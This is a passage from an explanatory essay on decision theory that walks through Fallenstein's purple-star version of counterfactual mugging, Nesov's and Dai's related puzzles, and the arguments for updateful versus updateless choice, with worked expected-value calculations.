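# Omega's ancient coin flip and the purple star: whether to choose what was best before the coin landed

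## The scenario and what the star's colour adds to it

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when it is unsure what its choices will lead to. Several of its best-known puzzles involve a being that can predict those choices, which writers on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and artificial intelligence, usually call Omega. Omega never lies and is very good at predicting what people will do, and everyone in the story knows this. In one such puzzle, the star case, Omega offers a person an option that does only harm in the world as it is, but that looks far better than the alternative when the two are judged from before a certain coin landed. The dispute is over which of these judgements the person should act on.

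Benja Fallenstein posted this scenario on LessWrong in February 2014. Omega appears to you and explains that a million years ago it tossed a coin that had a one in a thousand chance of landing heads, and the coin landed heads. Omega now gives you a choice. If you choose (A), it will create a friendly AI, a vastly capable artificial intelligence that reliably acts for humanity's good. If you choose (B), it will destroy humanity.

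The choice is hard because, before the toss, Omega predicted what you would choose if the coin came up heads, and its plans for tails depended on that prediction. On tails, it would have created the friendly AI if it had predicted (B), and destroyed humanity if it had predicted (A) or been unable to make a confident prediction. If the coin had landed tails, Omega would also have turned Alpha Centauri, the star system nearest to the Sun, purple. Alpha Centauri has never been purple.

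| What you would choose on heads | Heads (chance 1/1000): ordinary star | Tails (chance 999/1000): purple star |
|---|---|---|
| (A) | Humanity gets a friendly AI | Humanity dies |
| (B) | Humanity dies | Humanity gets a friendly AI |
| Omega can't tell | Depends on what you then choose | Humanity dies |

The right-hand column is strange because on tails Omega never appears to you. It acts on what you *would have* done if it had asked. The bottom row rules out doing well on both sides by being unpredictable, for example by tossing a coin of your own to decide. Omega's rule makes that the worst plan of all, because it brings certain ruin on tails and an even chance of ruin on heads.

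### The same choice, added up twice

We can assign the good outcome a value of 1 and the bad one 0, so that an option's expected value is the probability that things turn out well for humanity. Fallenstein's *SUDT* (2014) points out that any two numbers will do as long as the friendly AI gets the higher one.

An agent's *prior* is the set of probabilities it assigns before it takes some piece of evidence into account. Here the evidence is the result of the toss, so the prior is 0.001 for heads and 0.999 for tails. Judged from the prior:

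- (A) is worth 0.001 × 1 + 0.999 × 0 = 0.001
- (B) is worth 0.001 × 0 + 0.999 × 1 = 0.999

*Updating* means replacing the prior with probabilities conditional on what one has observed. You have Omega's word that the coin landed heads, and you have the star. An ordinary star was certain on heads and impossible on tails, so Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating, gives heads a probability of (0.001 × 1) / (0.001 × 1 + 0.999 × 0), which is 1. It doesn't matter how unlikely heads was to begin with. The tails column drops out, and what remains is this:

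- (A) is worth 1
- (B) is worth 0

Neither calculation contains a mistake, and the person who chooses (B) need not be confused about the facts. They can be as certain as anyone that the coin landed heads and that humanity is about to die by their choice. Unlike the person who chooses (A), they use that certainty to settle what they believe about the coin but leave it out of the calculation that guides their choice.

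You might leave out something you know because what Omega does on tails depends on your *policy*, a rule that fixes what you do in each situation you might face. Fallenstein's formal treatment makes this explicit. You make a decision in only one situation, when Omega has told you the coin fell heads, so there are two policies: choose (A) if told heads, or choose (B) if told heads. Each policy has consequences in both columns of the table, but you make the choice only in the left one. You will therefore prefer (B) if you compare policies by the prior, and (A) if you compare acts by what you now know. An *updateless* agent chooses a policy by the prior and follows it whatever it then observes.

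None of this needs a perfect predictor. Suppose that Omega's prediction is right with probability *q*, whichever option you are going to choose, and leave out the clause about failed predictions. Judged from the prior:

- (A) is worth 0.001 + 0.999(1 − *q*)
- (B) is worth 0.999*q*

(A) now gains something on tails, because Omega will sometimes mistake a person who would choose (A) for one who would choose (B). (B) comes out ahead when 0.999(2*q* − 1) is greater than 0.001, which happens when *q* exceeds about 0.5005. A predictor that is right 51 times in 100 is enough (0.509 for (B) against 0.491 for (A)), and at 90 per cent the figures are 0.899 and 0.101. An objector would therefore have to hold that Omega does hardly better than guess, not just that nobody could foresee a stranger's choice perfectly from a million years away.

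But that calculation depends on the condition "whichever option you are going to choose". If Omega predicted (A) for everybody, and nearly everyone did choose (A), it would have an excellent record, but a person who chose (B) would gain nothing whichever way the coin landed. A person can gain from choosing (B) only if Omega can pick out the people who would choose (B).

It also needs the biased coin. If heads has probability *p*, (B) beats (A) only when Omega's accuracy exceeds 1 / (2(1 − *p*)). For a fair coin that threshold is 1, so the two options merely tie even if Omega never errs. The prize and the penalty are the same size whether the coin lands heads or tails, so only the 999 in 1,000 chance of tails favours (B). Once one has updated on heads, neither the bias nor the accuracy makes any difference.

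### Nesov's hundred dollars

This scenario descends from Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009), which uses a fair coin and unequal prizes. Omega tells you that it has just tossed the coin and got tails, and asks you for $100. Nothing else in the world will change if you pay. Had the coin come up heads, Omega would have given you $10,000, provided it had predicted that you would pay on tails. Before the toss, being willing to pay has an expected value of −$100 × 0.5 + $10,000 × 0.5 = $4,950, while being determined to refuse has an expected value of $0. Once the coin has landed tails, paying is worth −$100.

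The title of Nesov's post is now the name for any case in which a predictor asks an agent to accept a loss on the ground that it would have rewarded the agent's willingness to do so if a coin had landed the other way.

Nesov rules out the easy reasons for paying. You learn of the game and the result at the same time, so you couldn't have signed a contract beforehand with a third party under which you lose $1,000 unless you pay Omega. Such a contract would have made paying a matter of plain self-interest. You also can't pay for the sake of your reputation, since Omega will never come back. Finally, Nesov stipulates that even on the many-worlds reading of quantum mechanics, where every possible result of a quantum event occurs in some branch of reality, the coin falls the same way in the overwhelming majority of branches. Almost no copy of you is collecting the $10,000 in another branch.

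This sets the mugging apart from Newcomb's problem, an older puzzle in which a predictor fills a box with money only if it predicts that you will leave a second box alone. In that puzzle, the person who makes the choice the predictor rewards ends up richer. LessWrong's reference entry calls the mugging a "mixed-upside" case, in which the benefits go to other possible selves.

Readers disagreed about the scenario at once, and the comments under Nesov's post still represent the disagreement fairly. One commenter suggested imagining that the coin had come up heads and Omega told you, with regret, that it would have given you $10,000 if you had been the sort of person who pays. You would then wish you were that sort of person, and the commenter argued that anyone who wants to be that sort of person should pay when asked. The reply was that the coin has already landed on the losing side, so handing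 over $100 now does nothing for anyone's chance of $10,000.

Another objection was that Nesov's calculation leaves out too much. One commenter invented No-mega, an equally trustworthy predictor who gives $10,000 to people who would have refused Omega. If an agent might meet either predictor, the better policy depends on how likely each meeting is. With Nesov's amounts, paying is better if the chance of meeting No-mega instead of Omega is below about 33 per cent. Others answered that Omega is standing there and No-mega is not, so the two don't deserve equal weight. That seems right as a reading of the story, but the objection has some force, because a prior covers every world the agent thinks possible. The calculations in Nesov's case and the star case are so simple because the story stipulates that there are only two worlds.

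### From the mugging to the star

Nesov's post dates from March 2009, but a commenter pointed out that the philosopher Kenny Easwaran had described a version of the idea in 2007 and credited it to someone named Korff. Later in 2009 Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* set out what became known as updateless decision theory, which has no explicit updating step and recommends paying. In 2010 Dai's *Late Great Filter Is Not Bad News* moved the coin toss a million years into the past. Fallenstein replied on 11 April 2010 with her own version, which replaced the coin with a digit of pi, and argued against (B). In February 2014 she changed her mind. In a post on the 7th, she described the biased coin, first as a recent toss and then as an ancient one with the purple star. She favoured (B), partly because the person who would never have lived on tails (an "l-zombie", her term) still makes a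 choice that Omega can predict. *SUDT* followed within weeks and supplied the formal model. Another post, on 28 February, repeated the conclusion with a different sign in which Omega would have turned the sky green if the coin had landed the other way.

Fallenstein deliberately raised the stakes from the hundred dollars in Nesov's mugging to the human race. She explained in 2014 that she had wondered whether people were thinking differently about the mugging because so little was at stake. Nesov's commenters had also raised the stakes, first with an Omega that wants fifteen murders instead of the $100, and then with one that wants the visible universe blown up.

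The labels differ from post to post. In both 2010 posts the agent has a button, and pressing it is (B). In *SUDT*, (H) is the option that brings the friendly AI on heads, so it is (A), and (T) is (B). Paying is (B) where there is money to pay, as in Nesov's case, or where a writer just speaks of "paying up". The side of the coin that leads to the request also varies. Nesov's Omega makes its request on tails and Fallenstein's on heads, while Dai's 2009 restatement of Nesov's problem as a short computer program has the agent pay on heads.

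### What the old date and the ordinary star change

Nesov's person never had an opportunity to commit to paying. But the day before, they didn't know how the coin would land, and if somebody had described the game to them then, they would have wanted to bind themselves to pay. LessWrong's entry reports general agreement that anyone who can commit in advance should do so, and says the dispute is only about someone who did not. The two standard theories of rational choice are causal decision theory, which counts only what an act brings about, and evidential decision theory, which counts whatever the act is evidence for. According to LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory*, both theories recommend refusing Omega when the request comes, though agreeing beforehand would have had value under both. So anyone who argues for paying can appeal to what the payer would have wanted before learning how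 the coin landed.

The star case takes that appeal away, and it needs both of its odd details to do it.

If Omega tossed its coin a million years ago, but nothing until today has shown which way it fell, the age of the toss makes no difference by itself. Until today, you knew no more about the result than if the toss were due tomorrow. If you had heard the terms last week, you would have put the probability of heads at one in a thousand and wanted to be bound to (B).

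Dai's 2010 scenario is similar. A million years ago, Omega hid a doomsday device in the solar system, predicted whether you would press a certain button, and tossed a fair coin. On tails, Omega did nothing. On heads, it set the device to destroy the Earth right after you pressed the button if it had predicted that you would press, and immediately if it had predicted that you would not. Dai answers that you should press, because if a catastrophe comes, a late one at least gives humanity the million years. The scenario matters here because a person in it can find out so little. Someone who is going to press the button would have lived through the same history on heads as on tails, up to the moment of pressing.

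In a version with the star but without the ancient date, Omega tosses the coin yesterday and immediately turns the star purple if the coin lands tails (ignoring the roughly four years the light would take to arrive). You can see the result in the sky today, but last week you had no such evidence and would again have wanted to be bound.

The toss came before anyone was born and its result has been in plain view ever since, so there was no earlier time in the person's life when the result was hidden. Someone who learned the terms at twenty, or at five, could have concluded straight away that the coin had landed heads and that (B) would bring only ruin. So could their parents, or anyone else who ever lived. An appeal to the person's earlier judgement therefore supports (A), the opposite of what it supported in Nesov's case.

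Humanity's survival alone would not show how the coin landed, because humanity also survives on tails if Omega predicted (B). Fallenstein's first version, in 2010, had this gap, and she added the purple star after an exchange with a commenter brought it to light. The star's colour depends only on the toss, so it provides evidence about the coin that your choice, actual or predicted, cannot affect.

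People have seen the star all their lives, but it becomes proof of heads only when Omega explains what it means. Before they hear of Omega, they have no opinion about its coin, so they have the evidence without knowing the result. No one who understood the terms and had seen the star has ever, on reflection, held the figure of 0.999 in favour of (B). To arrive at that figure, one has to set aside an observation that was available before anyone now alive was born.

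## The case for (A): nobody ever had a reason to commit to (B)

When Fallenstein argued against (B) in April 2010, she did not claim that people should always act on their latest information. She thought that anyone who can change their own way of making decisions should become updateless, and that anyone who builds an AI should make it updateless from the start. Such an agent pays in Nesov's mugging. She objected only to carrying this over to a case like that of the star, and her objection depends on why anybody should be updateless in the first place. Applied to the star case, the argument runs like this:

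1. The only good reason to act against what you now know is that an earlier self, going by what it knew then, would have been right to bind you to act that way.
2. An earlier self would have been right to bind you to (B) only if, for all it knew, the coin might have landed tails.
3. You have always known that Alpha Centauri is not purple, so every earlier self had the evidence that the coin landed heads.
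4. No earlier self, then, would have been right to bind you to (B).
5. You therefore have no reason to act against what you now know, which is that (A) brings a friendly AI and (B) destroys humanity.

Most of this comes straight from the story. The contentious claim is that only an earlier self can give you a reason to ignore what you know. Fallenstein supported it with a version of Nesov's game that costs $1 to enter before the toss. The plan of entering, and then paying the $100 on tails, has an expected value of $4,949, so it makes sense to pay the dollar, but once the coin lands tails, it makes sense to keep the $100. An agent that does what makes sense at each step will pay the dollar every time and never win anything, because Omega foresees that it won't pay the $100. LessWrong's entry on updateless decision theory calls such agents dynamically inconsistent.

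The way out is to settle on a plan and stick to it. Fallenstein acknowledged that paying the $100 is still not the best act given what you know once the coin has landed. You pay because an agent that always follows its newest information does worse. She described going by yesterday's knowledge as "just the best of the bad alternatives".

In the star case there is no such plan to stick to. If someone had explained the star and offered you a place in Omega's game for a dollar, at any time in your life, you would have declined. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *reframing lesswrong style decision theory as commitment*, describes the motive behind paying Omega as something like cooperating with your past self. On that description, you can choose (A) without failing to cooperate, because your past self never had a reason to commit to (B).

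Your past selves hadn't heard of the game, but people can commit themselves in general terms, without knowing which problems they will meet. *Disentangling four motivations for acting in accordance with UDT* describes a commitment to always act as you would have wanted to bind yourself to act, had you known about the problem when you made the commitment. What this requires depends on what you believed at that moment. If you made the commitment last year, you have to ask what you would have wanted then if Omega had explained its terms. You already knew the colour of the star last year, so you would have wanted (A).

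Some people could have had a reason to commit to (B). Alpha Centauri never rises over Norway, so a child in Oslo might hear about Omega's game before learning what colour the star is. For that short while, the child should think tails very likely and would be right to want to be bound to (B). Fallenstein's reasoning then supports (B) for someone who committed to it as such a child and (A) for nearly everyone else, even though they all know the same things when Omega appears. She acknowledged this sort of awkwardness, and granted that it is perhaps less elegant to justify being updateless from some arbitrary moment in a life than to demand consistency back to the big bang. But she argued that the kind of agent she proposed is more likely to win in the worlds we can't yet rule out.

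### Good news and good choices

Fallenstein was replying to Wei Dai's *Late Great Filter Is Not Bad News*, which is about both decision theory and humanity's prospects. The economist Robin Hanson uses the name "Great Filter" for whatever stops lifeless matter from developing into a civilisation that spreads across the stars. We see no such civilisations, so at least one step must be very hard. Hanson's *The Great Filter* argues that evidence of extraterrestrials would be valuable but probably bad news, because the easier it was for life to get as far as we have, the worse our chances from here. For the same reason, the philosopher Nick Bostrom hoped that probes would find Mars sterile.

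Dai thought this was a mistake and used two choices to show why. In one, Omega will toss a fair coin, either one minute from now or in five years, and wipe out humanity if it lands heads. You will choose the time of the toss in four years and 364 days, but Omega predicts your choice and acts accordingly. Today you should hope that your later self chooses the late toss, since that gives everyone five more years if the coin is going to land heads. But your later self will be tempted to choose the early toss, because if they are alive and about to choose it, they have already survived it, whereas choosing the late toss means facing it the next day. Dai thought they should still choose the late toss, because anything else would be inconsistent over time.

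The other choice involves the hidden doomsday device and the million-year-old coin, and there Dai recommends pressing the button. Dai claims that the two choices have the same structure. Dai then argues that if it is rational to choose a late filter over an early one whenever we have the choice, it makes no sense to treat learning that the filter is late as worse news than learning that it was early. According to Dai, people get this wrong because they think about what they themselves should expect to experience, when they should decide as though they were acting in every universe that contains a copy of them.

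The part about news does not hold up well. The commenter FAWS pointed out that a late toss is better than an early one, all else being equal, but an early toss known to have gone well is better than a late one that could go either way. Another commenter, Tyrrell McAllister, proposed that information is bad news if learning it lowers what you expect the world to be worth, given everything you know. We already know that humanity has come this far, so learning that a great danger is still ahead lowers our expectations, even if we would have chosen to put it there. Hanson replied that he wanted information to help him make choices now, given what he already knew, and that what he might have committed to before the universe began had little to do with it. Dai conceded that *Late Great Filter Is Not Bad News* might well be mistaken about this, since he had no good account of why we call anything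 good or bad news.

That concession doesn't change the advice about the button, which is what Fallenstein wanted to limit. On her view, Dai's two choices differ because no human being was around a million years ago to want anything. When the toss is due in a minute or in five years, someone alive today has good reason to want the late filter, and their later self might go against that wish. CronoDAS, another of Dai's commenters, objected more bluntly that he doesn't exist in universes with early filters, so nothing he does to favour late filters over early ones can matter.

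Fallenstein made a weaker claim. She set out to describe a case in which someone living two million years ago would want an AI to press the button, and to argue that we should still not build such an AI today, because we know how things turned out.

### A digit of pi and an AI with a button

In Fallenstein's scenario, you have built an AI, and Omega appears to the AI instead of to you. Omega offers the AI a button and explains that a million years ago it calculated a certain digit of pi, one too far along for the AI to work out in the time available.

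If the digit was even, Omega calculated whether the AI would press the button. If not, Omega immediately destroyed Earth. If so, it left Earth alone but turned Alpha Centauri purple. If the digit was odd, Omega made a doomsday device that will destroy the solar system if the AI presses the button. Omega adds that it never simulated you, the builder, as a conscious being, which is meant to rule out the possibility that you exist only within its calculation.

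Pressing is (B), and an odd digit corresponds to heads. An AI that can't calculate the digit will presumably give even and odd a probability of one half each, though whether it should treat a fact of arithmetic as a coin toss depends on which prior is right.

Dai restated the scenario in the comments as a short program for the whole universe. In ordinary words, with S for the procedure by which the AI decides, it goes like this:

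```
1   if the digit is even:
2       if Omega predicts that S presses:
3           turn the star purple
4       otherwise:
5           destroy Earth
6   otherwise:
7       let a million years pass
8       if S presses:
9           destroy Earth
10  let the universe run on forever
```

Line 1 looks up the digit of pi at position 10^100, and what happens next depends on whether it is even. On line 2, Omega works out what S would do if given a description of the situation, including the statement that Alpha Centauri does not look purple. Lines 3 to 5 act on the result immediately. If the AI would press, the star turns purple and humanity gets its future. If it would not, Earth is gone before any people live on it.

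Lines 6 to 9 run if the digit is odd. A million years pass, during which people evolve and one of them builds the AI. On line 8 the AI itself receives the description and decides. If it presses, it destroys Earth, whereas in Fallenstein's version it destroyed the whole solar system. Line 10 runs in every case, so the universe continues whether or not Earth was destroyed.

S gets exactly the same description on lines 2 and 8. On line 2, the AI that Omega is considering "sees" an ordinary star, even though a prediction that it will press is what turns the star purple. S can't give different answers on the two lines, so a builder who wants the AI to refuse when it really has the button must accept that Omega would also have predicted a refusal.

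To compare the two answers, we need to put values on the outcomes. Suppose survival forever is worth 1,000, a million more years followed by destruction is worth 1, and immediate destruction is worth 0.

| | Digit even | Digit odd | Expected value | Expected value if purple-star worlds count for nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI presses | 1,000 | 1 | 500.5 | 0.5 |
| AI refuses | 0 | 1,000 | 500 | 500 |

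Pressing scores half a point higher, entirely because of the extra million years. Either way humanity has an even chance of lasting forever, and the AI's answer decides whether it otherwise ends late or early. The result is therefore very sensitive to how much a future under a purple star is worth. With these values, refusing scores higher if that future counts for less than 99.9 per cent of a future under an ordinary star.

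Fallenstein's 2014 odds remove this sensitivity. Judged from a prior of 0.999 for tails, (A) does better only if worlds with a purple star count for less than about a thousandth as much as they otherwise would. Someone who cared only slightly less about such worlds would have to refuse in the 2010 scenario and choose (B) in the star case.

Dai asked how a builder who agreed with Fallenstein would get an AI to refuse, and observed that giving purple-star worlds a value of zero would do it. Fallenstein preferred to change what the AI believes. The updateless theory of the time included a "mathematical intuition module", which assigns probabilities to mathematical statements. The builder would tell this module that the universe's program does not produce a purple Alpha Centauri. The AI could then deduce that the digit is odd, and would compare a value of 1 for pressing with 1,000 for refusing.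 Fallenstein admitted that this was a little fuzzy, because nobody knew how such a module would work.

Fallenstein had a simpler argument for taking the builder's knowledge into account. Suppose that Omega had used the first digit of pi. That digit is 3, and no sane builder would want an AI to stake humanity's future on its being even. If the colour of a star tells you that a much later digit is odd, you likewise have no reason to build an AI that assigns a 50% chance to its being even. One commenter answered that the builder shouldn't need to put such facts into the AI, since a well-designed AI should be able to find out any logical fact that its builder knows. She replied that this avoided the hard version of the case, in which the builder has an observation that the AI lacks.

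### The gap that the purple star closed

Fallenstein's first wording did not include the star. If the digit was even and the AI was going to press, Omega did nothing. Fallenstein thought the builder could still tell that the digit was odd, reasoning that Omega would otherwise have destroyed Earth and there would be no builder.

FAWS showed that this doesn't follow. The digit can be even or odd and the AI can press or refuse, and the builder's existence rules out only the combination of an even digit and an AI that refuses. The builder would also be alive if the digit were even and the AI pressed. If the builder gives probability *r* to the AI's pressing, being alive raises the probability of an odd digit from one half to 1 / (1 + *r*). That is 1 if the AI is certain to refuse, but still one half if the AI is certain to press, in which case the builder has learned nothing about the digit.

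A builder who reasoned as Fallenstein first suggested would therefore be reasoning in a circle. They would conclude that the digit is odd, decide for that reason to make the AI refuse, and need the refusal to support the conclusion. FAWS said that this amounts to choosing the digit. Another commenter defended Fallenstein by comparing the case to free will. In a deterministic universe, your choices follow mathematically from the state of the world a million years ago, yet you can regard them as yours without thinking that you decide mathematical truths. Fallenstein rejected this defence. She agreed with FAWS that nothing the builder or the AI does has any bearing on the digits of pi, and she granted that her wording had a serious bug.

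She repaired it by adding the purple star. Once the builder has seen an ordinary star, the probability that the digit is odd is 1, whatever the estimate of *r*.

FAWS had already said that if the builder could know the digit independently of the AI's choice, the problem would just be a counterfactual mugging for very high stakes. Fallenstein agreed. Her position was that you should not pay in a mugging if you already knew, when you decided to become updateless, that the coin had landed on the losing side, but that you should make yourself, or your AI, pay in every mugging where you don't yet know that.

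FAWS also contains a doubt that the star helps to answer. Suppose the digit plays no part. Omega destroyed the solar system a million years ago if it predicted a refusal, and otherwise the button destroys it today. Everyone should want the AI to press, because a million years of history is better than none. Why should adding a 50 per cent chance of being lucky change that? It matters to a builder who can see the star, because that builder knows that humanity was lucky. Omega left Earth alone regardless of what the AI would do, and pressing the button would waste that luck.

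### Whether to build an AI that presses

Fallenstein advised builders who can't yet tell what the digit is to build an AI that presses, even after it finds out that the digit is odd. Those who build their AI afterwards should build one that refuses, because by then they know that pressing loses.

One commenter asked why, if evidence of an odd digit gives the builder a good reason not to want the button pressed, it doesn't give the AI a good reason not to press it. Fallenstein answered that the AI should be fully aware that it is about to wipe out humanity. The early builder makes it press anyway, because the only way to save humanity if the digit is even is to have the AI knowingly destroy it if the digit is odd. She thought it made sense to ask how a human should build an AI, but not to ask separately how an AI should act, since a human might listen to advice and a well-designed AI probably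 shouldn't.

Here she distinguished two kinds of ignorance. Yesterday you may have been unsure of the digit, and so had a reason to bind today's AI. A counterfactual version of you a million years ago would also have been unsure of it, but that person never existed and never bound anybody. In her view, consistency is worth the drawbacks of choosing by what you knew yesterday, but not those of choosing by what the counterfactual person would have known.

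A critic who had insisted on pressing conceded that if you can tell what the digit is, you are no longer taking a bet. Omega is then just offering to destroy the world, and you should say no. The critic allowed that the colour of some object in the sky might be enough to tell you, but only if the version of you that Omega predicts could have used the same difference. Dai's program does not meet this condition, since on line 2 Omega considers an AI that has been told about an ordinary star. Another commenter made a similar point about the builder's being alive and conscious. The AI that Omega predicts would believe this just as firmly as the real one, so the belief can't help the AI tell whether the digit is even or odd.

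Fallenstein replied that the builder may use information that the AI could not, because for the builder the digit has already been calculated. This is easier to accept when the builder and the AI are separate. In the star case, Omega speaks directly to the person who must choose, and the nearest thing to a builder is whatever made that person the way they are.

One of Fallenstein's supporters took up that question, arguing that if you find yourself refusing to pay Omega, your designer either failed to plan for such an encounter or somehow knew how the coin would land. Humans owe most of their design to natural selection, which does not plan ahead, so your refusal is probably good luck. The commenter still thought that people should modify themselves, and any successors they create, to act more as updateless decision theory recommends from now on.

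### Doing worse on average

The main objection in the comments, as one commenter put it, was that every time this sort of thing happens, an agent that updates as Fallenstein suggests will do worse on average than an agent that doesn't. On this view, an agent should take the best bet available, especially when the whole world is at stake.

The figures support this. On the values above, an AI that presses averages 500.5 and one that refuses averages 500. The gap is much larger in the star case. Among a thousand separate humanities, each with its own toss of Omega's coin, an average of 999, all with purple stars, get a friendly AI if the person whose choice Omega predicts would choose (B). If that person would choose (A), an average of only one does.

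Fallenstein's agent gives up less than this suggests. It pays whenever it committed before it could tell how the coin had landed, so it does as well as any updateless agent except in games where the result was plain before it committed. In the star case, the commenter's average for such a game is made up almost entirely of humanities with purple stars, and nobody who grew up under an ordinary star belongs to any of them. Among people who actually get the choice from Omega, those who choose (A) do better every time.

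A reader who liked her post made the related point that strengthening your commitments now can prevent Omega from foreseeing a bad decision in your future, but not from having foreseen one you would have made a year ago. The reader thought this was the most an agent could hope for if it started out unable to bind itself.

None of this will persuade someone who thinks the average over all thousand humanities is the right thing to care about. Nesov described that outlook in the comments under Dai's post. Theories like UDT are meant to give the best decision at any time without advance commitment, and their supporters think one should judge a situation as if from before the beginning of time, whatever one has since learned. Anyone who agrees has a reason to choose (B) that doesn't come from an earlier self, and so rejects the opening premise of the argument for (A). Fallenstein had said only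 that self-modification was the most convincing argument she knew for being updateless, which didn't rule out other reasons, and by 2014 she had found another argument.

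## The case for (B): the same decision procedure figures in both worlds

The argument that changed Fallenstein's mind in February 2014 starts from the tails world and the person whose choice Omega predicts there, without appealing to earlier selves. That person has seen an ordinary Alpha Centauri all their life, so they don't exist in a world where the star is purple. Omega's prediction is still about them, and humanity's survival depends on it.

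Fallenstein coined *l-zombie*, for "logical philosophical zombie", to talk about people like this. Philosophers use "zombie" for an imaginary human who has a working body and brain but no consciousness. An l-zombie doesn't have a body either. It is a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer program, that nobody ever runs. If somebody did run it, it would work through a particular person's thoughts, including "I think, therefore I am".

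She doubted that there are any. If space is infinite, or if one of several multiverse theories is true, every physically possible human brain exists somewhere. But she wasn't certain of that, and she thought the idea would also help with worlds where everybody exists but some people exist to a greater degree than others.

### A harmless mistake that Omega makes harmful

Suppose the universe is small and most possible people are l-zombies. Their programs all contain the same reasoning as yours, "I have experiences, so I must be real". If you can't count your own experience as evidence, you must conclude that you are almost certainly an l-zombie, since there are far more possible minds than a small universe has room for.

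Fallenstein refused to accept this. If everyone reasons from their experience to their existence, she argued, the l-zombies wrongly conclude that they exist, but nobody ever consciously thinks those mistaken thoughts. On that basis she provisionally endorsed updating on the fact that one is conscious.

The defence relies on the mistake's being harmless. What an l-zombie would decide normally makes no difference to anyone, but Omega has arranged an exception. Applied to the star case, her argument for (B) goes as follows:

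1. If the coin landed tails, nobody exists who has seen an ordinary star and hears from Omega that the coin landed heads.
2. The computation that such a person's mind would carry out still has a definite output, (A) or (B).
3. Omega's prediction matches that output.
4. The output therefore settles humanity's fate on tails as well as on heads.
5. The same computation with the same input can't give one answer on heads and another on tails. If it contains the reasoning "I exist, so the coin landed heads, so I should choose (A)", then it contains it on tails too, and humanity dies there.
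6. The output should therefore be the one that does best over both worlds, and by the prior that is (B).

We can also state this in terms of Bayes' rule. For a person looking at the sky, an ordinary star proves that the coin landed heads. But the update for the computation depends on whether its answer to the input "ordinary star" has consequences. It does whether the coin landed heads or tails, so receiving that input is no evidence about the coin, and the probability of tails remains 0.999.

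If this is right, it answers the 2010 argument, in which only an earlier self could give you a reason to ignore what you know, and no earlier self had wanted (B). Here the reason comes from what your decision procedure does on tails, which is the same whether Omega tossed the coin yesterday or a million years ago. Fallenstein called (B) only "most likely" correct, and said she had changed her mind partly because of problems with choices that affect whether you exist.

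The move from the fifth step to the sixth is the part of the argument most open to doubt. A defender of (A) can agree that the output is the same in both worlds and still deny that anything in the tails world matters, since the coin did not land tails.

### The decision as a sum over worlds

*SUDT* turns the reasoning into a formal model. Fallenstein presented it as a toy, good for spelling out calculations that people were already doing in their heads. It has these parts:

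| Part of the model | In the star case |
|---|---|
| *W*, the set of possible worlds | heads, tails |
| *P*, the prior over those worlds | *P*(heads) = 0.001, *P*(tails) = 0.999 |
| *I*, the set of situations in which you might have to decide, each including your memories and observations | one situation: the star is ordinary and Omega says the coin landed heads |
| the actions open to you in each situation | (A), (B) |
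| π, a policy, which assigns an available action to every situation in *I* | "choose (A)", "choose (B)" |
| *o*(*w*, π), the outcome of following policy π in world *w* | friendly AI for "choose (A)" on heads and "choose (B)" on tails, otherwise ruin |
| *u*, the value of each outcome | 1 for the friendly AI, 0 for ruin |

The rule is to choose the policy π for which the following sum, taken over every world *w* in *W*, is largest:

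Σ *P*(*w*) × *u*(*o*(*w*, π))

This gives the figures already calculated from the prior, 0.999 for (B) and 0.001 for (A). The model gives the same result when the toss is recent and there is no star, because the star only adds a detail to the description of the single situation.

An updateless agent can still respond to what it sees, because a policy can give a different answer for each observation. Suppose that on tails Omega went by what you would choose on seeing a *purple* star. The policy "choose (A) under an ordinary star and (B) under a purple one" would then bring the friendly AI in both worlds, for a value of 1. Such a policy doesn't help in the actual star case, because on tails Omega goes by what you would choose under an ordinary star.

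One reader pointed out that the model seems to assume that every coin lands before anyone acts, and asked what would happen if Omega decided whether to toss a coin based on the agent's action. This problem doesn't arise in the star case, because the odds of the toss don't depend on anyone's choice.

More seriously, the formula can't settle the dispute over (B). As *SUDT* acknowledges, it doesn't record which situations anyone actually experiences in which world, so it leaves out the fact that Omega never asks you anything on tails. Defenders of (A) think this fact decides the matter. The case for omitting it has to come from the argument about l-zombies.

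### Choosing the output of a program

Wei Dai had given the same advice five years earlier without mentioning consciousness. *Towards a New Decision Theory* has the reader imagine being an AI with source code S. The AI receives a string X containing all its memories and sensory data and has to return an output. It asks what would follow if S, given X, returned one output instead of another.

Every program that runs S on X then receives that output. A program that never runs S can also depend on what S returns, because it may contain a differently written procedure that always gives the same answers as S, or one that gives just the first digit of the answer. Dai treats the physical universe as a program of this kind. The AI assigns probabilities to the programs that might be the universe, has preferences about how they run, and returns the output with the best expected result.

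In Dai's version of Nesov's mugging, the AI starts with $100. If the coin lands heads and S answers "give $100", the AI ends with nothing. If the coin lands tails, it gains $10,000 provided Omega predicts that S would give the money on heads. With a perfect predictor the expected balances are:

- giving: 0.5 × $0 + 0.5 × $10,100 = $5,050
- refusing: 0.5 × $100 + 0.5 × $100 = $100

The difference is Nesov's $4,950. Dai doesn't assume a perfect predictor, though. The AI has to look at how Omega makes its predictions and judge whether answering "give $100" raises the probability of a "give $100" prediction enough. If it raises that probability by *d*, giving is better when 10,000 × *d* is greater than 100, so an increase of just over one percentage point is enough.

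The star case looks like this as a program, with X standing for everything you remember and observe, including the ordinary star:

```
1   if the coin lands tails:
2       turn the star purple
3       if Omega predicts that S, given X, chooses (B):
4           create a friendly AI
5       otherwise:
6           destroy humanity
7   otherwise:
8       let a million years pass
9       if S, given X, chooses (A):
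10          create a friendly AI
11      otherwise:
12          destroy humanity
```

S runs only on line 9, but line 3 depends on what S would return. (B) is the better output when 0.999 × *d* exceeds 0.001, so *d* must be more than about a tenth of a percentage point.

Dai's AI never updates, but in most cases it acts as if it did. *Towards a New Decision Theory* shows this with an urn of five red and five white balls. Someone draws the balls one at a time. Before each draw, the AI states a probability that the next ball is red, and its score rises with the probability it gave to the colour drawn. The best rule is to state the number of red balls left divided by the number of balls left. This gives 5/10 at the start and 4/9 after one red ball, the same probabilities that updating would give.

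The AI reaches this answer because, once it has seen a red ball, it can ignore every order of draws that begins with white. The programs for those orders never run S on the input "first ball red", and nothing else in them depends on what S does with that input. In the tails branch of the star program, S never runs on an ordinary star either, but line 3 makes the outcome depend on what S would do with that input. For Dai, an observation lets you ignore a world only if your response to the observation makes no difference there.

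### A million people in separate rooms

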